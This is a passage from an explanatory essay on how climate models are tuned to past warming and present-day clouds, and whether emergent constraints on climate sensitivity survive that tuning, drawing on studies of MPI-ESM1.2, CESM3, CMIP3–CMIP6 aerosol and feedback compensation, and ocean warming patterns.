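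Schmidt and colleagues also distinguish targets from quantities that developers only monitor. Developers investigate a monitored quantity only if it falls outside an acceptable range, which can be wide. Pre-industrial global temperature in the CMIP5 models ranged from 12.0 to 14.8 °C, although scientists know the real figure to within about half a degree.

Modeling centers differ in whether and how they tune to El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific that causes much of the year-to-year variation in global temperature. NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies monitored it without tuning to it. NCAR adjusted its convection formulas after new ones made the simulation of El Niño worse. The National Centers for Environmental Prediction, which makes seasonal forecasts, built about ten candidate models and chose the one that predicted El Niño best.

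### The model with a sensitivity of 7 °C

*Tuning the MPI-ESM1.2 Global Climate Model to Improve the Match* (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020), from the Max Planck Institute, is an unusually complete record of tuning a model to past warming.

In 2013 the institute's developers corrected several programming errors in their atmosphere model. They then found that its climate sensitivity had risen from 3.5 °C to about 7 °C, because low clouds over the tropics disappeared quickly as the climate warmed. The previous version had already warmed more than the Earth did in the twentieth century, so the new one seemed certain to do worse. But Mauritsen later wrote in a comment on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, that the new version had smaller errors than any earlier model from the institute in the aspects the developers usually checked.

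The modelers didn't want to put the programming errors back, and at the time they had no plans to add more cooling from airborne particles, so they decided to lower the model's climate sensitivity to about 3 °C. They discussed rejecting any value above 4 °C, and would probably have rejected any value below 2 °C.

Measuring sensitivity in the full model would have taken weeks or months for each attempt. Instead, the developers ran the atmosphere alone for ten years with observed sea temperatures, and again with the sea 4 °C warmer. The difference shows how much more energy the planet loses for each degree of warming, which is a measure of how strongly it resists warming. They then estimated

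new sensitivity = old sensitivity × (old energy loss per degree ÷ new energy loss per degree)

The loss per degree had fallen by about half, which gave the estimate of 7 °C. Both runs could finish overnight, so the developers could check the sensitivity as they changed the model's clouds.

The most effective change was to the mixing between shallow convective clouds and the air around them. With little mixing, rising air dried out the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere, where nearly all the model's low clouds were, as the climate warmed. Stronger mixing left more moisture between one and three kilometres up, where new cloud could partly offset the loss below. In an early test, the developers increased the mixing tenfold without making other parts of the simulation worse.

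Letting clouds form at lower humidity higher in the atmosphere reduced the model's climate sensitivity, but it also reduced rainfall over tropical land. The developers could also let clouds contain more ice. Warming turns some of that ice into liquid droplets, which reflect more sunlight, so clouds with more ice do more to limit the warming. But icier clouds reflect less sunlight before that happens, so the Arctic absorbed more of it in summer and the sea ice became too thin.

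After the first round of changes, the model's sensitivity gradually rose again to nearly 5 °C, and a full coupled run confirmed it at 4.8 °C. The developers found the settings responsible, but changing them produced a model with thin sea ice and dry tropical land. They reached an acceptable compromise after making it easier for stratocumulus, the low sheets of cloud common over cool oceans, to form beneath a layer of warmer air. The final sensitivity was 2.77 °C.

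The tuning worked. In 100 historical runs of a closely related version with the same atmosphere, the average warming followed the observations very well. Using a much simpler climate model, Mauritsen and Roeckner estimated that a sensitivity of 7 °C would have produced about 0.5 °C too much warming. Stronger cooling from particles could have cancelled the excess overall but would have made the later twentieth century too cold.

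In the invented ensemble, this would count as an adjustment to θ, because a lower sensitivity reduces both past and future warming. But the developers chose 3 °C based on their collective experience in 2014 rather than a careful calculation, so the model's final sensitivity is not independent evidence that the Earth's is close to 3 °C. They also set no limits on the individual cloud feedbacks, so errors in those feedbacks could cancel out. Mauritsen and colleagues say that the close match to past warming shows that the tuning worked, not that the model is good.

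Retuning can easily change the sensitivity again. The developers had to retune a coarser version of the same model, partly to get enough rain over tropical land, and its sensitivity rose to about 4 °C.

### Leaving the mismatch alone

The Met Office, the UK's weather service, by contrast, did not tune its CMIP6 models to past warming. Bodas-Salcedo, Gregory and colleagues (2023) explain in *Assessment of large-scale indices of surface temperature during the historical period* that the Met Office's development protocol excluded historical runs from tuning. However, its developers did make several improvements to ensure that human and natural influences together had a warming effect by the present day.

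At a 2020 workshop, users of the Met Office's model agreed that one of its main errors was in the historical simulation. The Met Office's revised protocol adds a few historical runs near the end of development, early enough for developers to make changes if the simulated warming looks wrong.

Before the release of the Department of Energy's E3SMv1, its developers carried out a historical run with a nearly final version and made no changes to improve the result. Mauritsen and Roeckner list the model among the sensitive CMIP6 models that were too cold in the later twentieth century. Past warming still played some part in its development, since the department had set its limit on cooling from particles for this model.

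The French institute IPSL also developed its CMIP6 model without using historical runs. After finishing the model, it chose which of about 12 such runs to publish as its first, partly by comparing them with a few historical observations. These runs differ only in their random weather and ocean variations, so the choice doesn't affect the model's sensitivity. But it could mislead a researcher who takes only the first run from each model and treats that run's match to the historical record as a fair test.

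### CESM3 in 2025 and 2026

The developers of CESM3 showed some of their work for CMIP7 while it was under way, and according to Hannay they had tried 302 configurations by 2 February 2026. The final tuning targets were the energy balance and the effect of clouds on it. The new model's sensitivity is lower than that of its predecessor, CESM2. Hannay attributes this to improvements in the cloud formulas, including the removal of an inappropriate limit on the number of ice crystals, so the decrease seems to result from better physics rather than from aiming for a lower sensitivity.

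The cooling from airborne particles also fell, from 1.6 watts per square metre in CESM2 to 0.7 in CESM3. Over the historical period, the weaker cooling partly offsets the effect of the lower sensitivity.

Throughout development, the CESM3 team closely tracked how well the model reproduced the historical record. Simpson (2025) reported that CESM2 had warmed too little over land for much of the twentieth century and that a development version of CESM3 did much better, probably because of the changes to particles. Simpson (2026), in *The current performance of CESM3 development simulations*, compared five historical runs made since August 2024, with "lots of tuning" between them. One version from December 2025 warmed too little in the late twentieth century. Particles had almost the same cooling effect in another version that warmed more, so the team was investigating unrealistic slow variations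 in the Southern Ocean instead.

Hannay did not list past warming among the final tuning targets. But after five comparisons, the developers know which versions match it, and that knowledge could influence which one they release.

### Selection without tuning

Developers can also move a model towards an observation without explicitly tuning to it. They might stop adjusting a sensitive setting once the warming looks right, or replace a formula they suspect of making the model too sensitive. Mauritsen and Roeckner acknowledge that their institute did something similar with an earlier model. The institute left alone some settings it thought would alter cloud feedbacks. For a long time it also saw no need to add the effect of particles on clouds, because the warming already looked reasonable.

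It is uncertain how many models are tuned to the twentieth-century climate record. In 2016, Isaac Held of GFDL told the journal *Science*, speaking of this record, that "all models have tuned it". RealClimate objected that the CMIP5 models warmed by between 0.25 and 1.17 °C from 1900 to 1999, far too wide a range for precise tuning. Among newer models, about half of those that Bodas-Salcedo and colleagues tested failed to match the global temperature record.

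This is good evidence that not every model is precisely tuned, but developers could still be discarding the worst versions. A scientist who had worked in Japan commented on the RealClimate post that modellers there did that at most, because historical runs took too much computing time. Mauritsen and Roeckner found fewer very sensitive models in CMIP3 and CMIP5 than they would expect if sensitivity varied at random from one development decision to the next. Developers may have discarded such models, or the ensembles may have been too small to include many extreme cases.

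The effect of tuning on an emergent constraint depends on what developers select. If they discard model versions that warm too much, this is range restriction, and the original fitted line between past warming and sensitivity should still hold. If they include or omit the effect of particles on clouds to match observed warming, they are adjusting φ, even if nobody considers it tuning.

Outsiders can't easily tell these cases apart without a record of the decisions. Mauritsen and Roeckner (2015) argued in *Tuning the climate sensitivity of a global model* that some tuning to past warming is practically unavoidable, so in many cases developers might as well do it explicitly.

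A predictor can be exposed to tuning even if nobody aims for it, because developers may change the same settings for another reason:

| Predictor | What developers do | Exposure to tuning (rough judgement) |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reflected by today's clouds | Adjust cloud settings at almost every centre to balance the planet's energy | High |
| Warming since the nineteenth century | Tune to it at some centres, use it to check or limit the model at others, and ignore it at the rest | From high to low, depending on the centre |
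| Arctic sea ice | Adjust ice settings, and sometimes clouds, until the amount of ice is acceptable | Fairly high |
| Spring drop in snow reflectivity | Occasionally adjust the brightness of snow, mainly for the energy balance | Moderate, mostly indirect |
| Year-to-year variation in global temperature | Monitor El Niño, and sometimes adjust convection or choose a version to improve it | Moderate, and difficult to control |

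## Did matching past warming erase its link to climate sensitivity?

Matching past warming mostly erased the link between sensitivity and total warming since the nineteenth century, although tuning may not be the only reason. Climate models with very different sensitivities simulate similar amounts of total warming, partly because the more sensitive ones tend to have more cooling from airborne particles. This cooling has changed much less since the 1970s, and over that period the more sensitive models still tend to warm more. But the oceans have warmed in a different pattern from the one the models simulate, so scientists can't safely use this relationship to rule out a high sensitivity.

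### Two models with the same past

Forcing is a change in the Earth's energy balance that makes the planet warm or cool. Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of about 3.7 watts per square metre. A simple energy budget then gives

warming so far = climate sensitivity × (total forcing − heat uptake) ÷ 3.7

Heat uptake is the energy that the planet, mainly the ocean, is still absorbing. It is subtracted from the forcing because the surface has so far responded only to the remaining forcing.

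*Why Hasn't Earth Warmed as Much as Expected?* (Schwartz, Charlson and colleagues, 2010) gives figures for 2005. Long-lived greenhouse gases and ozone together had a forcing of 2.95 watts per square metre, heat uptake was about 0.37 watts per square metre, and the Earth had warmed by about 0.8 °C. The IPCC's best estimate of the forcing from particles at the time was −1.2 watts per square metre, with a range of −0.6 to −2.4.

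That range leaves room for two very different invented models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Climate sensitivity (°C) | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Forcing from greenhouse gases and ozone | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| Forcing from particles | −1.10 | −1.92 |
| Heat uptake | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Warming so far (°C) | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Both models match the record with plausible amounts of particle cooling. If both used −1.2 instead, model A would warm by 0.75 °C and model B by 1.7 °C, and it would be clear which was closer to the observations.

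The difference matters later because particles fall out of the air in about a week, while much of the carbon dioxide stays for a century or more. Suppose countries clean up the particle pollution, greenhouse forcing reaches 5 watts per square metre, and heat uptake rises to 1 watt per square metre. Model A then warms by 2.2 °C and model B by 4.9 °C.

Particle cooling is therefore a good candidate for φ, the part of the invented ensemble that changes the predictor but not the outcome. In the 2000s, it was an open question whether stronger particle cooling was compensating for higher sensitivity in real models.

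### A suspiciously narrow range

Schwartz, Charlson and Rodhe (2007), in *Quantifying climate change*, noticed that simulated past warming in the IPCC's 2007 report varied less than the uncertainty in forcing would suggest. The report put total human forcing between 0.6 and 2.4 watts per square metre, a factor of four, but twentieth-century warming in its 58 runs from 14 climate models ranged only from about 0.5 to 1.0 °C, a factor of two. The models also differed in sensitivity, so their warming should have varied by more than the forcing did.

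Schwartz and colleagues suggested that the range of simulated warming might be narrow because the models didn't cover the full range of possible forcings, or because the sensitive models used weaker total forcings. Either way, they wrote, the narrow range "gives a false sense of the certainty that has been achieved".

Both explanations were partly right. In *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, Kiehl (2007) compared the forcings used in a wide range of models. Total human forcing varied by a factor of two across the models, a narrower range than the IPCC's, and models with higher climate sensitivity tended to have lower total forcing. Much of the difference in total forcing came from particles, whose effect varied threefold.

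*Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?* (Knutti, 2008) found the same relationship in CMIP3, with a correlation of about −0.5 between sensitivity and total forcing. Most modelling groups hadn't published their forcings, so Knutti used estimates other researchers had derived from each model's energy budget. These estimates have an uncertainty of about 10% and could slightly exaggerate the correlation, because an error in a model's estimated feedback would push the estimates of its sensitivity and forcing in opposite directions.

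Knutti thought it unlikely that the correlation had arisen at random. Developers choose which formulas and forcing data to use, and whether to include uncertain effects such as mineral dust, land use or the influence of particles on clouds. Any of these choices might depend on how well the simulated warming matches observations. Ocean heat uptake, the other quantity that could hide a high sensitivity, had no correlation with sensitivity in CMIP3. Knutti's explanation is that ocean heat uptake results from many interacting processes, so developers can't easily adjust it.

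### How much a correlation of −0.5 matters

To find out how the correlation affects forecasts, Knutti ran a simpler climate model, Bern2.5D, many times with different sensitivities and amounts of particle cooling. He then chose sets of runs with average sensitivity and forcing similar to CMIP3's, but with different correlations between the two.

In the first set, sensitivity and forcing were uncorrelated. A second set used the CMIP3 correlation of −0.5. Its temperature range was about 20% narrower, and its average warming was almost the same. With a correlation of −0.8, the range shrank by more than half in the twentieth and early twenty-first centuries. Even this effect was small by 2100, because greenhouse gases dominated the forcing by then.

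So the trade-off in CMIP3 was real but too weak to explain the whole narrow range, and removing it would not have changed long-term forecasts much. This is reassuring about the forecasts, but not about past warming as a predictor. Particle cooling matters less by 2100, so adjusting it can make a model match past warming with little effect on the model's long-term forecast.

Knutti also found that the CMIP3 models matched past warming even though only 7 of 23 included the best-known effect of particles on clouds, which is to make them brighter. If the missing effects added 0.5 watts per square metre of cooling, the simulated warming would no longer match the record. With 1 watt per square metre, it would fall to about half of what was observed. To match the record again with the extra 0.5 watts per square metre of cooling, the models' average sensitivity would have to rise from 3.2 °C to at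 least 5.2 °C.

Knutti concluded that particles probably cooled the climate less than most particle models suggested. That inference is reasonable if the climate models' sensitivities are about right. But someone who uses the observed warming to estimate particle cooling can't also count the models' match to that warming as evidence for those sensitivities.

A more recent paper, *Energy Budget Constraints on the Time History of Aerosol Forcing*, uses observed warming and ocean heat uptake to estimate aerosol forcing at −1.1 watts per square metre for 2005–2014, with a range from −1.8 to −0.5. That range still allows models similar to both of the invented ones.

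### False certainty or ordinary calibration?

Eight scientists, including Knutti, replied to the criticism by Schwartz and colleagues in *Assessing uncertainty in climate simulations* (Forster, Hegerl and colleagues, 2007). Several of them were lead authors of the IPCC report. According to RealClimate (2007), they argued that the criticism had ignored or misinterpreted several of the report's main findings.

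In a 2008 paper, Knutti proposed treating past warming like sea-ice cover or El Niño, as something developers compare with observations while building a model, because they already know how much the Earth has warmed. Scientists who calibrate simple climate models do this openly. They try many combinations of settings, keep those that fit the record, and expect the surviving settings to be correlated. The same correlation need not be a problem in a larger model.

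The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Neither considers the match to past warming an independent test of the models, and Knutti says that reproducing twentieth-century warming doesn't make a model correct. He also points out that scientists attribute recent warming to human activity mainly because of its pattern in space and time, not because models match the global average temperature.

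Knutti is right that calibration produces such correlations. If someone starts with every plausible combination of sensitivity and particle cooling and discards those that don't produce about 0.8 °C of warming, the remaining combinations will show a strong negative correlation between sensitivity and total forcing. Their spread will be a fair estimate of the range consistent with the record. But modelling groups don't work this way. A group that has already built a model with a sensitivity of 4.5 °C, and then includes an uncertain particle effect because it improves the match to observed warming, still has a model with a sensitivity of 4.5 °C. The group has learned something from the observed warming about the combination of sensitivity and particle cooling, but nothing about sensitivity alone.

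Knutti accepts part of this. He warns against reading CMIP3 as the formal result of a calibration, because it doesn't cover the full uncertainty and nobody knows what range of models it started from. The complaint about false certainty is therefore fair, at least as a complaint about presentation. The IPCC had described the runs as "good simulations" of past warming, and most readers would have assumed that the models could have failed to match it.

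Schwartz and colleagues also suggested giving every model the same forcing and comparing the warming, which would show how much the models' responses differ. Separately, they suggested running the models across the full range of possible forcings, which would show how much of the uncertainty the published runs had left out.

### Compensation between feedbacks

Particle cooling can hide a model's sensitivity without changing it. Huybers (2010), in *Compensation between Model Feedbacks and Curtailment of Climate Sensitivity*, looked for a different kind of compensation, among the feedbacks that determine sensitivity. If developers had adjusted these feedbacks to offset one another, the models' forecasts would span too narrow a range.

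Huybers used the relation

climate sensitivity = 1.15 ÷ (1 − f)

where f is the total strength of the feedbacks and 1.15 °C is roughly the warming without any. As f approaches 1, sensitivity rises faster and faster. It is 2.9 °C at an f of 0.6, 3.8 °C at 0.7 and 5.7 °C at 0.8, so even a modest increase in the spread of f adds many very high sensitivities.

In 12 CMIP3 models, f was the sum of three feedbacks: one from clouds, one from the reflectivity of snow and ice, and one from water vapour combined with changes in how temperature falls with height. If these feedbacks were independent, the variance of f would be the sum of their variances, 0.016. It was about half that, 0.008, because models with strong cloud feedback tended to have weaker feedbacks elsewhere. Cloud feedback had a correlation of −0.7 with the water vapour feedback and −0.4 with the snow and ice feedback.

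The 95% range for climate sensitivity was about 2.0 to 5.5 °C with the compensation and 1.9 to 8.0 °C without it. Huybers didn't consider either range a good estimate of the Earth's sensitivity. The calculation assumes that f follows a bell curve, and the models are not fully independent. But the calculation shows how much the upper end of the range depends on a correlation that few people had examined.

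Huybers considered four explanations for the low variance. Chance is the easiest to dismiss. When he shuffled the feedbacks between models 100,000 times, the variance was as low as the actual value in only 0.3% of the shuffles.

Some of the compensation could come from how researchers measured the feedbacks. They calculated cloud feedback by subtracting the other feedbacks from the total, so overestimating one of the others would make cloud feedback look too weak. But even in what seemed to be the worst case, this error produced less compensation than the models had.

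The feedbacks could also be physically linked. In one British model, climate sensitivity depended most on the setting for how much surrounding air mixes into rising convective clouds. Less mixing carried more water vapour to high altitudes, which strengthened the water vapour feedback. It also left fewer low clouds in the middle latitudes to begin with, which weakened the cloud feedback. Developers who changed this setting for any reason would create a negative correlation between the two feedbacks without trying to.

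The remaining explanation is that modellers had selected for a reasonable result. Huybers illustrates this with two fair dice. Their numbers are unrelated, but if you keep only the throws that add up to 7, a high number on one always comes with a low number on the other. He then drew random feedbacks with twice the spread found in the models and kept the combinations with a sensitivity between 2.2 and 4.2 °C, which were about 40% of the total. Among these, cloud feedback had correlations of −0.6 with water vapour feedback and −0.3 with snow and ice feedback, close to the correlations in the actual models.

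This shows that selection could produce the compensation by itself, but not that it did. The experiment also failed to reproduce a positive correlation of 0.6 between the two other feedbacks, so at least one more process was probably at work. Huybers thought that developers probably examine surprising results more closely than expected ones, rather than rejecting models just for having an unusual sensitivity. In a large perturbed-parameter ensemble, for example, 6 of 414 stable versions had a negative sensitivity. The researchers investigated these six, found an unphysical interaction between the ocean and tropical clouds, and excluded them. Excluding them was sensible, but the researchers would have been less likely to notice errors in versions with an ordinary sensitivity.

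Huybers agreed with Knutti that correlations are natural in calibrated models, but he objected to counting the same evidence twice. This would happen if developers had already used past warming to choose their models and someone else then used the same warming to narrow the models' range of sensitivities.

### CMIP5 and CMIP6

The compensation changed between generations of models. *Correlation Between Cloud Adjustments and Cloud Feedbacks* compares cloud feedback with the forcing from carbon dioxide itself, which also differs somewhat between models. In CMIP5, models whose clouds amplified warming more tended to have a weaker forcing, which kept their sensitivities closer together. In CMIP6, the correlation between cloud feedback and forcing was weakly positive, so it no longer narrowed the range of sensitivities. The result depends on how the forcing is defined, particularly in CMIP6.

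*Compensation Between Cloud Feedback and Aerosol-Cloud Interaction in CMIP6 Models* (2021) found that models with a stronger cloud feedback also had more cooling from the effect of particles on clouds, and that the two offset each other over the historical period. Knutti suggested in 2008 that the same cloud formulas might control both. If so, developers could produce this compensation without looking at a temperature record.

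By CMIP6, however, the models matched the warming record less closely. *On the climate sensitivity and historical warming evolution* (Flynn and Mauritsen, 2020) compared 27 CMIP5 models with 25 from CMIP6. The average transient climate response rose from 1.7 to 1.9 °C, yet the newer models warmed less over the historical period. On average, they were colder than the observations from about 1940 and nearly caught up only in the early twenty-first century. Their total warming also varied more from model to model than in CMIP5, and it was not strongly related to their transient response.

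Flynn and Mauritsen attribute this to too much particle cooling in many of the models. The timing fits, but they couldn't confirm it by comparing the two generations' forcings directly, because the necessary experiments existed only for CMIP6. Even when a model matches the observed warming, different combinations of forcing and response can produce the match, as Smith and Forster (2021) point out in *Suppressed Late‐20th Century Warming in CMIP6 Models*.

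### Starting the clock in the 1970s

Particle cooling grew quickly with industry until about 1970. After that, air quality rules in some countries offset growing pollution in others, so global particle cooling changed little while greenhouse gases kept rising. A predictor that covers only the later period therefore leaves out most of the compensation.

The two invented models show why this works. Suppose that greenhouse forcing, less the extra heat uptake, rises by 0.8 watts per square metre after the 1970s, while particle cooling stays constant. Model A then warms by 0.43 °C and model B by 0.97 °C. Since both warm by 0.8 °C in total, model A must have warmed by 0.37 °C earlier, while model B cooled by 0.17 °C.

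Most of the climate models that Flynn and Mauritsen examined warmed too little before 1970, and about half offset this by warming too much afterwards. The models' transient climate response was related to their warming after 1970 but had no apparent relationship with their warming before then. No model with a transient response above 2.5 °C had a realistic amount of recent warming.

Jiménez-de-la-Cuesta and Mauritsen turned this into an emergent constraint in 2019. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *New study determines Earth's climate sensitivity from recent global warming* gives their best estimates as 1.67 °C for the transient climate response and 2.83 °C for climate sensitivity. Tokarska and colleagues published a similar constraint in 2020, as did Nijsse and colleagues, whose predictor was the warming from 1975–1985 to 2009–2019. Nijsse compares the results for the transient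 response:

| Constraint | Models | Period | Best estimate (°C) | 5–95% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiménez-de-la-Cuesta and Mauritsen | CMIP5 | 1970–2005 | 1.7 | 1.2–2.2 |
| Tokarska and colleagues | CMIP6 | 1981–2017 | 1.6 | 1.2–2.0 |
| Nijsse and colleagues | CMIP6 | 1975–2019 | 1.68 | 1.0–2.3 |

The agreement is encouraging, but the three studies are not independent measurements, because they use much the same observed warming and CMIP6 models descend from CMIP5 models. Nijsse's CMIP5 and CMIP6 estimates are more useful evidence, because they differ by only 0.1 °C even though CMIP6 has many more models with a high response. The choice of years has a larger effect. Models whose runs stopped in 2014 gave a best estimate of 1.54 °C, mainly because the final decade then overlapped with a temporary slowdown in warming.

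Climate sensitivity is harder to estimate this way because it isn't proportional to recent warming. Nijsse uses

climate sensitivity = warming ÷ (s − e × warming)

where s represents the growth in forcing and e represents heat going into the deep ocean. With the values 0.357 and 0.18, which Nijsse uses in an illustration, a warming of 0.5 °C corresponds to a sensitivity of 1.9 °C, a warming of 0.8 °C to 3.8 °C, and a warming of 1 °C to 5.6 °C. A small error in the warming therefore makes a big difference at the upper end.

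Using the full period and CMIP6, Nijsse estimated a sensitivity of 2.6 °C, with a 5–95% range of 1.5 to 4.0 °C. But for the period that Jiménez-de-la-Cuesta and Mauritsen had used, Nijsse's CMIP5 range was 0.7 to 8.4 °C, compared with the 1.7 to 4.1 °C they had reported. Nijsse attributes most of the difference to cutting off a physically impossible part of the curve and correcting a coding error in the range calculation. The recovered predictor is thus much better at estimating the transient response than the eventual warming.

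### What if developers tune to recent warming too?

Some centres openly tune their models to match past warming, including the Max Planck Institute, which lowered the climate sensitivity of MPI-ESM1.2 to do so. If enough groups did the same, the new predictor could become unreliable too.

Models don't seem to have matched past warming closely so far. The CMIP5 models in Nijsse's analysis warmed by 0.30 to 1.16 °C between 1975–1985 and 2009–2019. Past warming also still correlates with climate sensitivity. In *Sea-surface temperature pattern effects have slowed global warming and biased warming-based constraints*, Armour, Proistosescu and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of 0.68 between climate sensitivity and the rate of warming from 1981 to 2014 across 59 CMIP5 and CMIP6 models.

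How a group tunes its model matters more than whether it does. Lowering the model's sensitivity is a θ adjustment, which leaves the model reasonably close to the line. Adding particle cooling would be a φ adjustment, but it mostly affects the warming before 1970, so it is a poor way to fix the later trend. However, the timing of particle forcing varies considerably between CMIP6 models, and particle cooling that grows after 1970 could still mask some of a model's sensitivity.

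Huybers's worry about counting evidence twice is also less serious for emergent constraints than for methods that start from the spread of the models. An emergent constraint uses the line fitted through the models, which range restriction does not change. Researchers could check for a remaining effect by refitting the line without the models that modelling centres say they tuned to match past warming, though informal selection would be harder to remove.

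### The pattern of warming

Armour and colleagues found a more serious problem, which has little to do with tuning. They first repeated the usual calculation, which uses the relationship between past warming and sensitivity across models. The Earth warmed by 0.18 °C per decade from 1981 to 2014, which gave an estimated sensitivity of 2.7 °C, with a 5–95% range of 1.5 to 3.9 °C. They then asked whether the relationship found in the models also applies to the Earth.

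Global warming depends on where the ocean warms. Extra warmth in the western tropical Pacific helps the planet lose energy to space. In the eastern tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean, it sets off feedbacks that amplify the warming. Cloud feedbacks in these two regions account for much of the difference in climate sensitivity between models. From 1981 to 2014, the western Pacific warmed strongly while the other two regions cooled, but the models simulated fairly even warming, with slightly more in the eastern Pacific and at high latitudes.

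To measure the effect, Armour and colleagues compared ordinary historical runs of eight models with runs of the same atmosphere models using observed sea temperatures and sea ice. For each run they calculated an effective sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide if the feedbacks of 1981–2014 continued. In the ordinary runs, this was nearly as high as the model's long-term climate sensitivity. With the observed sea temperatures and sea ice, it averaged only 2.1 °C, with a range of 1.3 to 3.2 °C. It hardly changed in the models with a low sensitivity but fell substantially in the others.

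Armour and colleagues then estimated how fast each model would have warmed with the right ocean pattern. The correction averaged 0.09 °C per decade by one method and 0.05 °C by another, and it was larger for the more sensitive models. After the correction, all eight models warmed at close to the observed rate, and little correlation remained between recent warming and climate sensitivity.

These corrected rates were calculated, not fully simulated, but the researchers also tested the idea in a full climate model, CESM1-CAM5. In one set of runs they moved the winds around Antarctica closer to observed values, and in another they added meltwater from the Antarctic ice sheet. Both changes made the ocean pattern more realistic and slowed the model's global warming. Nobody had yet run these tests in a model with a sensitivity above about 4 °C, which would be a much stronger test.

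The argument also assumes that the ocean pattern is largely independent of sensitivity. If a low-sensitivity planet were more likely to produce the observed pattern, correcting for it would discard evidence against a high sensitivity. Armour and colleagues mention recent studies that suggest the opposite, that stronger cloud feedbacks make it easier for the eastern Pacific to cool.

*Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity and Transient Climate Response biased* reports that applying the simple energy budget to the simulated historical period in eight CMIP6 models underestimated the models' own sensitivity by about 12%. Runs with the observed ocean pattern gave even lower estimates.

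In the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, warming since the 1970s was the strongest evidence for the upper limits on both climate sensitivity and the transient response. The IPCC had already judged it more likely than not that constraints based on this warming were too low, but couldn't say by how much. Armour and colleagues think the upper limits now have weaker support, particularly for the transient response, but they don't conclude that sensitivity is high. Other evidence, including the cold of the last ice age, still counts against very high values, and a separate assessment that didn't use recent warming as an emergent constraint gave a very likely range for sensitivity of about 2 to 5 °C.

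Because of the pattern problem, tuning to recent warming may also leave a model with a sensitivity that is too low. This can happen when a group lowers sensitivity until the global average matches observations, while the simulated ocean still warms in the wrong places. The θ adjustment would work as intended, but it would be cancelling the error in where the ocean warms.

Geographical patterns may eventually help to separate particle cooling from sensitivity. Climate models simulate more warming in the northern hemisphere than in the southern since 1950, whereas the observed contrast has moved in the opposite direction. An analysis by He (2026) attributes the mismatch to an exaggerated response to greenhouse gases in the models, and finds that it is larger in models with high sensitivity. The same analysis uses slower variations in the contrast, which the models reproduce, to estimate the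 forcing from the effect of particles on clouds at −0.6 ± 0.3 watts per square metre. Its likely range is 57% narrower than the IPCC's, which would make it harder for highly sensitive models to match past warming by simulating strong particle cooling.

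## Does matching today's clouds settle how much the climate will warm?

Matching today's clouds rules out some values of climate sensitivity but leaves a wide range. Researchers have built versions of a single climate model that have nearly the same clouds today but respond very differently to warming. Almost every modeling group tunes its clouds to observations, and may therefore have learned little about the future by doing so. In some parts of the tropics, however, the processes that determine today's amount of cloud also determine how much disappears as the climate warms, so correcting one should help to correct the other.

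### Two formulas for rain

In *Uncertainty in Model Climate Sensitivity Traced to Representations of Cumulus Precipitation Microphysics*, Zhao, Golaz and colleagues (2016) built three versions of an atmosphere model then in development at GFDL. The versions differed only in how water in convective clouds turns into rain. Climate models handle this crudely. One common kind of formula turns all the water above a threshold into rain, and the other turns a fraction of the water into rain.

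The two formulas can produce the same cloud today but different clouds in a warmer climate. Suppose a rising cloud condenses 3 grams of water per kilogram of air. Removing everything above a threshold of 1.5 grams leaves 1.5 grams in the cloud, and so does removing half. If the same cloud condenses 3.3 grams in a warmer climate, the threshold still leaves 1.5 grams, but removing half leaves 1.65.

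Rising clouds release the leftover water into the surrounding air, where it sustains other clouds. As the climate warms, tropical convection moves less air upward. With a fixed threshold, nothing offsets this decline, so low and middle clouds shrink and the planet absorbs more sunlight. With a fractional formula, each kilogram of rising air leaves more water behind, which offsets some or all of the loss.

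Zhao and colleagues used a threshold for rain in one version of their model and mostly fractional formulas in the other two. They tuned each version separately to present-day observations, changing only the numbers in its rain formula. Then they ran each one with observed sea temperatures, and again with the sea 2 °C warmer everywhere.

| | Threshold | Fractional, first version | Fractional, second version |
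|---|---|---|---|
| Net effect of clouds today (W/m²) | −24.2 | −24.7 | −24.8 |
| Low cloud cover today (%) | 37.0 | 36.3 | 34.7 |
| Rainfall today (mm per day) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.01 |
| Change in the net effect of clouds (W/m² per °C) | +0.57 | −0.1 | −0.38 |
| Warming per unit of extra energy (°C per W/m²) | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

The net effect of today's clouds varies by less than 3% between the versions, but the measure of sensitivity in the last row is about 70% higher in the threshold version than in the second fractional one. All three generally matched or outperformed most of 22 CMIP5 models on seven measures of present-day climate, including rainfall, air temperature and wind. The least sensitive version did slightly worse than the other two, though Zhao and colleagues suspected that tuning other parts of the model would close some of the gap. They hadn't found an observation that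 clearly favoured one version.

The last row differs from climate sensitivity because warming the sea evenly leaves out melting sea ice and the extra warming near the poles. But other researchers have found that this kind of experiment is a good guide to how cloud feedbacks differ between full climate models.

In the invented ensemble, the rain formula would be close to ψ, which affects the outcome but not the predictor. Once developers have retuned the clouds, the choice of formula hardly affects the present climate, so they can't determine which formula to use by matching today's average clouds. Zhao and colleagues concluded that modellers can "engineer climate sensitivity" this way. They also saw that scientists could use this to test a proposed emergent constraint on models whose sensitivity they have deliberately changed.

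### Near-optimal versions of one French model

Peatier, Sanderson and Terray (2021) searched much more widely for versions that match the present. In *Evaluating parametric sensitivity of climate feedback in the CNRM-CM6-1 model*, they describe 102 versions of the atmosphere in a French CMIP6 model, made by varying 30 settings at once. They ran each version for three simulated years with the observed sea temperatures of 1979 to 1981, and again with the sea about 4 °C warmer.

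About a hundred runs can't cover every combination of 30 settings, so Peatier, Sanderson and colleagues (2022) also fitted an emulator, a statistical formula that predicts a version's climate and feedbacks from its settings. In *Investigating Parametric Dependence of Climate Feedbacks in the Atmospheric Component of CNRM-CM6-1*, they used it to find settings that gave the smallest errors for each of a series of climate sensitivities, from 3.8 to 10.1 °C. They measured the errors with a score that combined four annual averages.

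Versions near both ends of this range had large errors, and no candidate scored better than the version the developers had released. But 65% of the candidates had errors no larger than the ordinary spread among seven climate models from different groups. These acceptable versions had sensitivities from 4.14 to 7.22 °C.

So the observations did help, cutting the width of the range from 6.3 to 3.1 °C. What remained was still twice as wide as the IPCC's likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C, and all of it was higher. The team could get a lower sensitivity from this model only by accepting larger errors, so its high sensitivity probably comes more from its equations than from its settings. If so, tuning it to today's climate can't fix the problem. (The 65% is not a probability, because the team chose the candidates to cover the range.)

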